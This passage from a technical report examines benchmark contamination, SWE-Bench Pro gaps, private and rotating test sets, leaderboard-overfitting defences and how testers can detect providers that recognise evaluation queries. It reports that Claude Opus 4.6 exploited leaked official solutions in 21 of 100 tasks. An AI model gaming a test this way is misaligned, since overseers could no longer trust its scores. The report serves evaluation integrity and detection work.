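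| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The average gap is about 10 points, larger than the worst gap on GSM1k. But nobody matched the commercial tasks to the public ones for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems, and scores depend heavily on which projects are chosen. Scale Labs found some projects on which every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks and others on which some models solved more than half.

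Suppose a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two random draws of 11 and 18 projects from the same pool would then differ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{11} + \frac{15^2}{18}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

A gap of 10 points is less than twice that, so an unlucky choice of start-ups could produce it. The four gaps also aren't independent evidence, because all four models were tested on the same projects.

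The differences between the gaps are more informative, since harder projects should lower every model's score. GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so it is only just significant. Picking out the largest and smallest of four gaps also makes the difference look more significant than it is. Claude may also be better at the kind of code that start-ups write.

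Contamination probably contributes something. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, hoping that AI developers would leave them out of training data. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have since attached warnings about memorisation to their scores on the benchmark.

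A model can also find an answer during the test. Morph describes a user's report that the test environment contained each project's later history, including the official solution, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes changing the environment to prevent this. If the commercial tasks have the same flaw, both scores rise and the gap between them stays the same.

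Conditional treatment could widen the gap only if the provider can tell public tasks from commercial ones. Both arrive in the same format from the same agent software, so a provider that recognised the format would give both the stronger configuration, and the comparison would not reveal the conditional treatment.

### Gaps that the testers create

Some gaps come from changes in the test conditions. When SWE-Bench Pro came out, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, a gap of about 8 points. Those runs were limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, which Scale AI acknowledged lowered the scores. Scale then reran the public tasks with 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5's listed public score is now 41.8%, at a high reasoning setting, and Morph's table shows it beside the old commercial score of 14.9%. The apparent gap has grown to 27 points, mostly because the public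 and commercial runs no longer have the same turn and cost limits. The reasoning setting matters much less. On the commercial tasks, Deng and colleagues measured 15.7% at the high setting and 14.9% at the medium one.

Faulty tasks cause a different problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had become contaminated. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Some instructions omit details that the hidden tests require. In one task, the instructions specify one space at the start of a line, but the tests require two.

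A model that passes such a task has either guessed the missing detail or seen the answer. The highest score from developers' own tests is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, and 200 of them are broken, as OpenAI's automated review found, then the model must have passed at least 63% of the broken ones. That could be because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, because a good programmer can often infer a missing requirement from the surrounding code, or because the model had memorised the answers.

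Repairing only one set can also create a gap. In September 2026 Scale released a checked version of the public set with 642 tasks. If the tasks it removed were mostly impossible, public scores will rise, and the gap will widen unless Scale cleans the commercial tasks in the same way. Errors in a test set can also hide real differences between models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had tied on the original.

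### Running the same weights locally and through the API

A tester can separate problems in an open-weight model's weights from problems in the service by giving both sets of questions to a local copy of the model and to the API. This design is inferred from the simple model of conditional treatment, not taken from a published result, and nobody has measured how well it works in practice.

Suppose the genuine weights score $s_P$ on the public questions and $s_N$ on the new ones. The difference, $s_P - s_N$, includes any contamination and any difference in difficulty. A host sometimes answers with a cheaper configuration that scores $c$ points lower on either set. It recognises a share $r_P$ of the public questions and $r_N$ of the new ones, and gives those the genuine model. Through the API, the scores are therefore

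$$s_P - (1 - r_P)c \quad \text{and} \quad s_N - (1 - r_N)c,$$

and the gap between them is

$$(s_P - s_N) + (r_P - r_N)c.$$

The gap on the local copy is $s_P - s_N$. Subtracting it from the API gap cancels the effects of contamination and difficulty, leaving $(r_P - r_N)c$.

For example, a contaminated model might score 80% on the public questions and 75% on the new ones when the tester runs it locally. The host uses a cheap configuration, which lowers scores by 10 points, for any question it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 90% of the public questions and 10% of the new ones, the model scores 79% and 66% through the API. The gap is 5 points locally and 13 through the API, so the service accounts for 8 of the 13 points.

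| Local gap | API gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No problem, or the host treats both sets alike |
| 5 points | 5 points | Contamination or harder new questions |
| None | 8 points | Something in the service |
| 5 points | 13 points | Both |

If the gap appears in both places, the tester still has to distinguish contamination from difficulty. Testing an older model that can't have seen the public questions helps, as it did with GSM1k, because any gap in that model's scores must come from difficulty. The tester can also reword the public questions. A large drop in score suggests that the model memorised the original text, although a strong model may answer the reworded questions correctly even if it has seen the originals.

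The local copy and the API need the same settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurts memorised answers most, so a host with a higher default temperature could shrink a contaminated model's gap without doing anything wrong. The cheap configuration may also lose more on one set than on the other. If a host secretly replaced the model with one that had memorised the public questions, the API gap would grow even if the host treated everyone the same. An API-only gap is therefore good evidence of a problem with the service, but weaker evidence that the host recognises tests.

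The design also fails if the host recognises the tester's account. Then $r_P$ and $r_N$ are both 1, the extra gap is zero, and the host passes. Sending the new questions from an account that isn't linked to the tester would restore the comparison.

### Closed models and several hosts

With a closed-weight model, the tester can only compare scores obtained through the API. If the model scores 79% on public questions and 71% on new ones, the developer can say that the new questions are harder, and the tester can't run the model locally to rule that out. Testing older models and using carefully matched questions can make that explanation less plausible, but these checks can't distinguish contamination from conditional treatment, because the model does better on the public questions in both cases.

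Comparing several hosts of the same model can help explain a gap. If one host has an 8-point gap and the others have none, the questions can't be the cause, and neither can the weights if all the hosts run the same ones. For a large open-weight model, this may be cheaper than renting enough hardware for a local run. Comparing gaps is also fairer than comparing overall scores, because a technical fault that lowers a host's scores by 5 points on both sets doesn't change its gap. Some faults will still change it, such as a limit on answer length when the new questions need longer answers.

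Agreement between hosts proves less, because several could be using the same trick or, with a closed model, reselling the same developer's service. A tester who compares many hosts should also expect false alarms. Testing 20 honest services at the 5% significance level would flag about one by chance.

### How many questions the comparison needs

Even with perfectly matched questions, a small test can miss a real gap. If the true scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of questions needed in each set is approximately

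$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the bell curve. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

In the report's first example of conditional treatment, the provider scored 79% on a panel it mostly recognised and 71% on one it mostly didn't. To detect that gap, a tester needs

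$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.79 \times 0.21 + 0.71 \times 0.29)}{0.08^2} \approx 460$$

questions in each set. If the cheap configuration were only 2.5 points worse than the strong one, the same recognition rates would produce a gap of 2 points. Telling 79% from 77% takes about 6,700 questions per set, more than five times the size of GSM1k.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a test of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting, starting from a score of 79%:

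| Questions in each set | Smallest gap likely to show up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18 points |
| 276 | 10 points |
| 500 | 8 points |
| 1,205 | 5 points |
| 6,700 | 2 points |

SWE-Bench Pro has 276 commercial tasks. With a private set that small, adding public questions helps only a little. Even with an unlimited number of them, the smallest detectable gap is about 7.6 points. A provider that swaps in a well-quantised model would almost certainly go undetected.

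Separating the causes takes even more questions, because the local runs add random error. If the local copy scores 80% on both sets and the API scores 79% on one and 71% on the other, detecting the extra 8-point gap takes about 850 questions per set, assuming all four scores are independent. The real number should be lower, because the local copy and the API answer the same questions and will tend to get the same ones wrong.

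Asking each question several times does not replace having more questions. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the company Specific Labs describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private business software. Eight combinations of model and agent software made 640 scored attempts, an average of 80 per combination, or eight per task. The top score was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1. If the tasks were all equally hard, 80 attempts would give a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the repeats would add nothing, and the margin for estimating its score on similar tasks would be about 30 points.

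## Private test sets and what they protect

To compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, a tester needs questions that the provider hasn't seen, and the obvious way to get them is to keep some unpublished. Keeping them private protects well against contamination, because questions that aren't on the web can't get into training data from there. It protects less well against recognition, because when a closed-weight model is tested through an API, its provider receives every question, along with the tester's account details.

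### What a tester can withhold

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks into one score. The design is the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure and their evidence that the scores measure it.

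The makers can hide each part of the content separately, and each protects something different.

| What they hide | What becomes harder | What a provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Memorising the answer key | Recognise the questions and work out the answers |
| Questions | Training on them, or matching them against a published list | Recognise the tester's account, the format or the timing |
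| Marking rules | Tailoring the style of answers to the marker | Train on the questions, if those are public |
| Weights of the questions | Neglecting whatever counts least | Recognise the test by any of the usual signals |

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, typically publishes the test questions and hides only the answers (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). Entrants submit predictions and receive a score. Hiding only the answers would protect a language-model benchmark much less, because a provider could pay experts to answer a few hundred public questions. Unlike hiding the answers, hiding the questions also makes a benchmark harder to recognise.

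### Private questions and a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues want benchmark makers to hide the content of their tests so that developers can't train on it, but to publish the design so that outsiders can judge whether a benchmark measures what it is named for. A test of "general intelligence", for example, might turn out to consist mostly of programming. The researchers compare five existing tests with this ideal.

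| Test | Content | Design | What limits it as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the American university entrance exam | Confidential | Published, with studies of how well scores predict university grades | Students remember little of the paper, but a provider can store all of it |
| Face-recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and detailed reports | Vendors submit their algorithms for testing |
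| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Unpublished | Broad categories published, specifics hidden | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors | Open rating method | Developers can tune models to a known rating system |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Almost all public | Fully documented | Developers can train on the questions |

The SAT and the NIST tests come closest to the ideal, but both rely on conditions that a tester of closed-weight models doesn't have. Vendors give NIST their software, and NIST keeps the pictures. Someone testing a closed-weight language model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. The precedents are therefore good evidence that the public can trust a secret test, but weaker evidence that the test would stay secret if its questions were sent through an API.

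### Why an unpredictable test rewards broad preparation

Hiding the questions may also change what developers train for. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues treat testing as a game. The tester announces how it will choose the tasks, the developer decides what kind of model to build, and the tester then draws the tasks and publishes the score. If the tester announces a fixed list, the developer's best move is to build the model that does best on that list. The paper proves that a fixed list that leaves out some useful tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society.

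Suppose instead that the tester draws one task at random from a hidden pool. The developer then does best by choosing the model $\theta$ that maximises

$$E_{f \sim \tilde\pi}[f(\theta)],$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the model's score on task $f$ and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. Say that mathematics, programming, translation and medical advice matter equally to users, and that the tester has tasks only for the first two. A developer who knows this will neglect translation and medicine. A developer who thinks all four are equally likely to come up will prepare for all four, which is what users want, even though the tester couldn't have tested two of them.

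The result depends on the developer's belief. If $\mu$ describes how much each task really matters, the loss to society is at most

$$4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

$B$ is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\tilde\pi$ give to the same set of tasks. A developer who expects the hidden test to be mostly mathematics will still train mostly for mathematics. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs about the test can't always be measured.

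Repeating the test also gives the developer evidence about what is in the pool. If the developer sees $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, and there are $|F|$ possible tasks, the bound on the loss becomes

$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + |F|}.$$

With 400 possible tasks and 8 seen each week, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 weeks. Showing fewer tasks each week slows this down but makes the weekly scores noisier.

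Truong, Wang and colleagues review other economic models in which secrecy can backfire. Hiding the rule can make an evaluation less accurate if the evaluator doesn't know what the people being evaluated believe about the rule. Those people may also pool their results to work it out.

These arguments are about training and don't extend to conditional treatment. *Strategic Evaluation* assumes that the developer chooses a single model, which both takes the test and serves the public. Its analysis doesn't cover a provider that uses two configurations, one for testers and one for the public. Such a provider has no reason to stop just because it is uncertain about the questions, as long as it can recognise the tester.

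### A private set is unseen only once

A single complete test through an API sends every question to the provider's servers. The provider may not have the answers, but it could store the questions, have someone solve them, train on them, or check for them in later tests. For example, GPT-5 was tested on SWE-Bench Pro's unpublished commercial tasks in 2025, so OpenAI had received material from them before GPT-5.4 was tested on them.

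A tester can ask the provider not to keep the questions. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, requires every provider whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention. It still calls the puzzles it sends them "Semi-Private", because it accepts that some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that the scores people care about come from fresher questions.

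Such agreements can conflict with other safety rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that this policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than hand over its questions on those terms, according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system that it said gave customers the same privacy as zero retention, as Constellation Research reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

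A provider that deletes the questions can't train on them or match later requests against them, but the tester can't verify the deletion from outside. Deletion also doesn't prevent recognition during the test, because a provider can notice that a request comes from ARC Prize's account without having stored any questions.

A stricter rule is to count only results from the first time a provider receives the questions. SEAL applies something like it by blocking models that may already have been exposed to its prompts through an API. This protects well against training on leaked questions, but it requires a new set of questions for each new model from a provider that has already taken the test. It also rules out the main use of a panel, since questions that a tester repeats are no longer new to the provider.

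ARC Prize also keeps a separate set for offline testing. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes 120 Semi-Private tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and another 120 fully private tasks, which it calls "theoretically free from leakage". Under ARC Prize's 2025 competition rules, programs run on the fully private set without internet access, so they cannot send the questions out. The rule also excludes every model available only through an API, including most of the models people pay for. Testing these models with similar protection would take special hardware, such as a secure enclave.

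ARC Prize watches the gap between public and Semi-Private scores to find out whether the Semi-Private set has leaked. Public tasks are easier to overfit, so a shrinking gap may mean that the Semi-Private tasks have been exposed too. But the gap also shrinks when models can solve nearly everything in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder than the Semi-Private ones, so a leak of the Semi-Private tasks would widen the gap.

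ARC Prize also uses the gap to screen outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and Semi-Private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. That limit is strict for 120 tasks. If a program solves half of such tasks on average, luck alone gives its Semi-Private score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A program that had not gamed the benchmark would exceed the 3-point limit about half the time, even if its public score exactly matched its true solve rate.

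### How scores alone give a hidden test away

A developer can fit a model to a hidden test without ever seeing the questions, as long as it can submit repeatedly and see the scores. For example, suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, so nobody can do better than 50% except by luck. A developer submits 400 lists of random guesses, and about half score slightly above 50%. The developer keeps those lists and, for each question, takes their majority answer. The combined list will score about 57%, although its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%.

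Blum and Hardt describe this attack and prove that the error it creates grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of hidden questions. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse, and Kaggle's rounding at the time, to five decimal places, was far too fine to help.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the developer's previous best. Scores are error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size $\eta$.

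1. The organiser marks the new submission on the hidden questions and keeps the result secret.
2. If the error rate is lower than the best published one by more than $\eta$, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again.

With a step $\eta$ of 1 point and a best error rate so far of 20%, a submission that gets 19.5% of the questions wrong is reported as 20%, and one that gets 18.4% wrong is reported as 18%. The developer can't tell a tiny lucky improvement from no improvement, so they can't combine hundreds of lucky accidents. The published score can also improve only about $1/\eta$ times, which limits how much the developer can learn about the test set.

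Let $R_t$ be the published score after submission $t$, and let $R_D(f_i)$ be the true error rate of submission $i$ on an endless supply of similar questions. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest difference, at any time, between the published best and the true best:

$$\max_{1 \le t \le k} \left| \min_{1 \le i \le t} R_D(f_i) - R_t \right|.$$

With a suitable $\eta$, this error is very probably no more than a constant times

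$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, this expression is about 0.15 and $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 0.32. Both omit constants, so they show how the error bounds grow but don't predict actual errors. With 100 times as many submissions, the Ladder's figure rises only to 0.17, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ rises tenfold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. This limit holds even if the developer fixes every submission in advance and learns nothing from the scores, because a finite set of questions gives only an estimate of the true error rates.

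The organiser may not know what step size to choose, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ question by question. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest through this version. The protection hardly changed the ranking, and the few swaps among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant.

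*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a related idea for researchers who have their own data and want to check their conclusions repeatedly against a hidden set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the open data with its average on the hidden data. If the difference is below a threshold that includes random noise, the algorithm returns the open score, so the researcher learns only that the model hasn't overfitted. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

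Suppose a model scores 80% on the open questions and the threshold is 3 points. If its hidden score is 79%, the reported score is 80%. If its hidden score is 70%, the reported score is roughly 70%, and the budget shrinks. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few checks reveal overfitting.

Neither method works well against a determined provider. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a participant with many accounts weakens the Ladder, because the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Both methods are also designed for cases where only scores leak, but testing through an API gives the provider the questions. The Ladder would also be a poor way to report on a panel because it never publishes a decline, so customers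 would still see 80% after a service dropped to 74%.

### What happened to test sets that people reused

The theory describes the worst case. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) argued that Kaggle contests frequently showed significant overfitting to the reused test set, but a much larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 contests. The 2019 study compared the public rankings, which contestants had seen repeatedly, with final rankings from data used only once.

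Results were similar in image recognition, where researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that differences between the old and new pictures largely explain the drop.

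Fregonara and colleagues also measured how much models gain when their training settings are chosen with the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings in each run. They then picked the best combination twice, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing with the test set gained nothing in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. In 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model type, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When the test set was used to choose settings for every model, the rankings barely changed.

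Honest reuse does so little damage partly because models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar mistakes, so a hundred submissions don't amount to a hundred independent tries. Most developers also want to know only whether their latest model is better than the last, which is close to what the Ladder reports. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

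These studies are good evidence that ordinary use of scores won't ruin a private set quickly. They are weaker evidence about a provider that sets out to cheat, because the contestants and researchers were mostly trying to build good models. They also cover only leakage through scores, and a language-model provider can usually read the private questions during the test, which probably gives it a bigger opportunity to cheat than the scores do.

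### Who checks the checkers

Outsiders cannot find flawed questions in a test set they cannot read. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and other developers could examine those tasks and debate the estimate. The benchmark's private commercial tasks may be better or worse, but only Scale AI and its partners can check.

Publishing a few sample questions helps a little, because readers can see what kind of question the models face, though the owner chooses which ones to show. The language-skills benchmark *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) keeps its test items private and releases examples that aren't part of the live test. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) publishes a commitment to its hidden questions, which lets a third party audit that part of the test without seeing it. A commitment is generally a short code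 computed from the data, and if the data later changes, it no longer matches the code. This can prove that the owner hasn't swapped the questions, but it doesn't correct faulty ones.

The owner may also have a stake in the results. Scale AI supplies training data to companies whose models it ranks, and Truong, Wang and colleagues worry that its clients' training data may resemble its tests. That resemblance could favour the clients' models even if no test questions leaked.

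The best-known dispute over a private test set concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for its development, and in January 2025 critics objected that Epoch AI had been slow to disclose this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally promised not to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the first scores had no way of knowing that OpenAI had access its competitors lacked.

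Epoch AI responded with a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. A much lower score on these than on the rest would suggest that a model had learned the other solutions. The holdout doesn't protect against recognition, because OpenAI has the questions. It can also reveal only large effects. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, 50 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of other problems for comparison.

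ARC Prize also takes money and computing credits from AI developers, and has rules to manage the conflict of interest. It names all its donors, gives them no privileged access to unpublished tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about any developer in which they have an interest. Outside academics review its methods, though not every result. These rules are about as much as a test's owner can offer while keeping the questions secret. They make favouritism harder to hide, but readers still have to trust that ARC Prize follows them.

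### Whether private benchmarks last longer

Benchmarks also stop being useful when the best models all get nearly the same score, which researchers call saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private questions alone as a long-term defence.

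Their measure starts from the scores of the best model, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$. They divide the difference by an estimate of its random error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1 - s_1) + s_5(1 - s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions. The index $S$ is 1 when the five models tie and approaches zero as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if $S$ is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60.

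This formula has $\sqrt{n}$ where the usual formula for random error has $n$. The change was meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it also means the index indicates saturation more readily. If the top five models on a 1,000-question test range from 90% to 85%, the index is about 0.70. With the usual formula it would be practically zero, because 1,000 questions are enough to tell 90% from 85%. The order of the benchmarks is more reliable and stays much the same under either formula.

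A bigger problem for the comparison is that only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The best possible result for private tests would have been that none of the four was highly saturated. But 31 of the 60 benchmarks weren't highly saturated, so four picked at random would all come from that group about 6% of the time. A simple count could therefore hardly have detected a benefit, however large. The study also uses a single snapshot of the scores, so it shows only that these four looked about as saturated as the public benchmarks at the time, not that private benchmarks saturate as fast.

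Saturation also reveals little about recognition. Models that really improve will saturate even a perfectly secret test, as students would if they all learned the syllabus. If one provider recognised a test and cheated, its score might pull away from the others, and the index would fall. The study's finding is a reason to write more and harder questions. Researchers would have to compare a service's scores on the same kind of question before and after its provider received the set to learn whether private questions resist recognition.

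## Refreshing and rotating test questions

Testing a model through an API shows the provider every private question, so a tester who wants unseen questions has to keep finding new ones. They can take them from recent events or publications, have people write new batches, generate them from templates, or draw on a reserve prepared earlier. All four methods make memorised answers less useful, but a provider can still recognise the new questions by their format or by the account that sends them.

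| Source of new questions | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events or publications | Contest problems, news or papers that appeared after a model's training | Questions the model is unlikely to have seen | The material ages, and updates can slow down |
| Newly written batches | Experts' time | Original questions on any subject | High cost, and strong models may solve them at once |
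| Templates | A fixed pattern and changing values | Any number of questions with known answers | Models and providers can learn the pattern |
| A reserve | Unused questions from the original pool | Questions much like the old ones | The pool runs out, and may leak before use |

### How quickly a panel becomes recognisable

Suppose a tester runs a panel in regular waves, and each question in use has a 30% chance per wave of becoming recognisable to the provider. After $k$ waves, a question is recognisable with probability

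$$1 - 0.7^k.$$

If the tester never changes the panel, about 99% of it is recognisable after 12 waves. Now suppose the tester replaces the oldest quarter before each wave. The panel soon settles into four equal groups, which have been through 0, 1, 2 and 3 earlier waves, and the recognisable share is

$$\frac{0 + 0.30 + 0.51 + 0.657}{4} \approx 37\%.$$

Replacing a random quarter would leave about 47% recognisable, because some old questions would survive for many waves.

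The 30% is an assumption, and a provider that stored every question it received would do much better:

| Share replaced before each wave | Recognisable at 30% per wave | Recognisable if the provider stores everything |
|---|---|---|
| None, after 12 waves | 99% | 100% |
| A tenth | 68% | 90% |
| A quarter | 37% | 75% |
| Half | 15% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The earlier provider's strong configuration gets 80% of questions right, and its cheap one gets 70%. On the fixed panel, its score would climb from 70% to almost 80% over the 12 waves, which would look like steady improvement even though customers got the same service throughout. On the rotating panel, the score would rise to about 73.7% and stay there. It would still be too high, but by a constant amount, so later changes in the score would mostly reflect real changes in the service.

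A rotating panel also lets the tester compare familiar and unfamiliar questions in every wave. In this example, the provider would score 70% on the newest group and about 76.6% on the oldest. Detecting that difference takes about 700 questions of each age, so a 500-question panel would need roughly six waves of data. The groups would also have to be equally hard.

### Questions from recent sources

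The best-known refreshed test is LiveBench. *LiveBench* (White, 2024) presents it as a way to limit contamination without relying on human or AI judges. Its makers drew questions from recent datasets, papers, news articles and film synopses, and gave each one an answer that a program could check. In June 2024 they promised new questions every month. The schedule has since slowed to a complete refresh every six months, according to *LiveBench*, a guide in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library. If a tester ran such a set monthly and the 30% assumption held, about 83% of its questions would be recognisable by the last wave before a refresh.

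The current version, LiveBench 2.0, was refreshed in November 2026. Five of its seven parts now test longer work such as coding, research and using a browser. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* that Gemini 4 Neon leads with 87.4%, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied at 84.9%. These scores are already high, so fresh questions haven't kept the test difficult for the best models.

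LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records each contest's date. A tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, or compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. This works only while the set contains problems newer than the model's training data. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, release 6 was still the latest public set of code-generation problems on 10 July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy evaluations.

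When a benchmark adds new questions without removing old ones, its overall score can still mostly measure performance on the old ones. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a set of programming tasks with planned monthly updates, grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 in June. If the June set included all the May tasks, only about 16% of it was new. Reporting scores by date keeps results on new questions separate from results on old ones. LiveMathematicianBench, which uses multiple-choice questions based on theorems from recent papers, reports accuracy for each month.

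### ArxivRollBench's public and private scores

ArxivRollBench builds a new private set every six months, uses it for one round of testing and then publishes it. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher key that people use once and throw away. A program makes the questions:

1. It takes recent papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, in eight fields from physics to economics.
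2. It samples a passage of a few paragraphs, leaving out text that is heavy with formulas or tables.
3. It turns the passage into a question of one of three types. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fit missing sentences into gaps, or pick the real continuation from four options.

To estimate how far public benchmarks flatter a model, Liang and colleagues pair each public benchmark with a private set from the same field. If the model's accuracy is $P$ on the public one and $C$ on the private one, the pair contributes

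$$\frac{2(P - C)}{P + C},$$

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 60% on the public benchmark and 30% on the private one gets 0.67. They average this over the pairs and add the same ratio for the benchmarks that have no partner. The 14 totals they list run from 0.48 to 1.41, with the Qwen and Phi families highest.

These figures are weak evidence of contamination because the two kinds of test are so different. Putting sentences in order may be harder than answering a public exam question, which alone would produce a positive score. Liang and colleagues also calculate a version based on models' rankings, which partly corrects for this because a test that is harder for every model doesn't change their ranking.

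The marking causes a bigger problem. The sentence-ordering example has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Yet Qwen3-14B got only 4.7% on the computer-science questions, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got 31.0%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens and required an exact match, so the larger model probably ran out of space or used the wrong format. If so, its low private score would make its public scores look inflated.

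The questions may not have been entirely new to every model either. The results come from a set called 2024b, but the models include Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, which came out in 2025. If the name refers to the second half of 2024, those models could have trained on the papers, even though nobody had published the questions. When a question asks which passage comes next, training on the paper helps a model almost as much as training on the answer.

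### Newly written batches

People can write questions on subjects that recent publications don't cover, and they can match the difficulty of an older test, as the writers of GSM1k did. But strong models can use up a new batch very quickly. Between 1 April and 15 May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a three-day workshop. Zibrowius (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, describes what happened when they tested language models on them:

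| Stage | Attempts | Questions still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One each by five models | 41 |
| 2 | 20 each by three of those models | 16 |
| 3 | Three each by two models that reason for longer | 2 |

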